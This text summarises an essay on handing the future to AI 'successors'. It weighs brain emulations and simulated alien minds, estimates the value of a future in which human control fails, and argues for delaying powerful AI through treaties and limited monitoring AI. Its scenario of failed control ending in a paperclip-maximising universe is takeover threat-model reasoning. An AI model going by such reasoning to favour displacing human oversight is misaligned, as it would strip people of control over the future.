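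Emulations of human brains would be good successors, because they would begin with human values. The writer doubts that anyone will build them before machines reach human-level ability. Developers could instead copy only the morally important features of human or animal brains, which would be much easier if those features are simple. They might also adapt an idea of Christiano's and simulate the evolution of an alien species, hoping to produce minds that sympathise with values other than their own.

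The writer guesses that a future run by something like an unknown alien species would be worth about 10% as much as one under human control, and hopes that deliberate design could raise the figure. No calculation supports this number. If it is right, and a failed attempt to keep control would lead to a worthless universe of paperclips, the attempt is better than accepting the aliens only if it has more than a 10% chance of success. If better design made a future run by the successors worth 40%, the attempt would need more than a 40% chance.

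But the writer also expects lasting competition to eliminate agents that pursue one fixed goal, such as making paperclips. A failed attempt at control might then still lead to something like the alien species. If so, people would lose little by trying, except the effort they could have spent designing better successors.

Good successors would face the same competition as everyone else. Honesty might last among agents that can check on one another, and curiosity might last unless something that used fewer resources replaced it. Care for the weak would be harder to preserve, because the weak can offer little in return. Designers could also make an irreversible mistake, such as handing the future to machines that behave like conscious beings but feel nothing.

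The writer would therefore try to delay the most powerful systems, using international agreements and more limited AI that can detect and stop dangerous rivals. People would then have longer to learn which successors are worth creating. But by the same argument, they couldn't wait indefinitely without stagnating or falling behind someone who hadn't waited.
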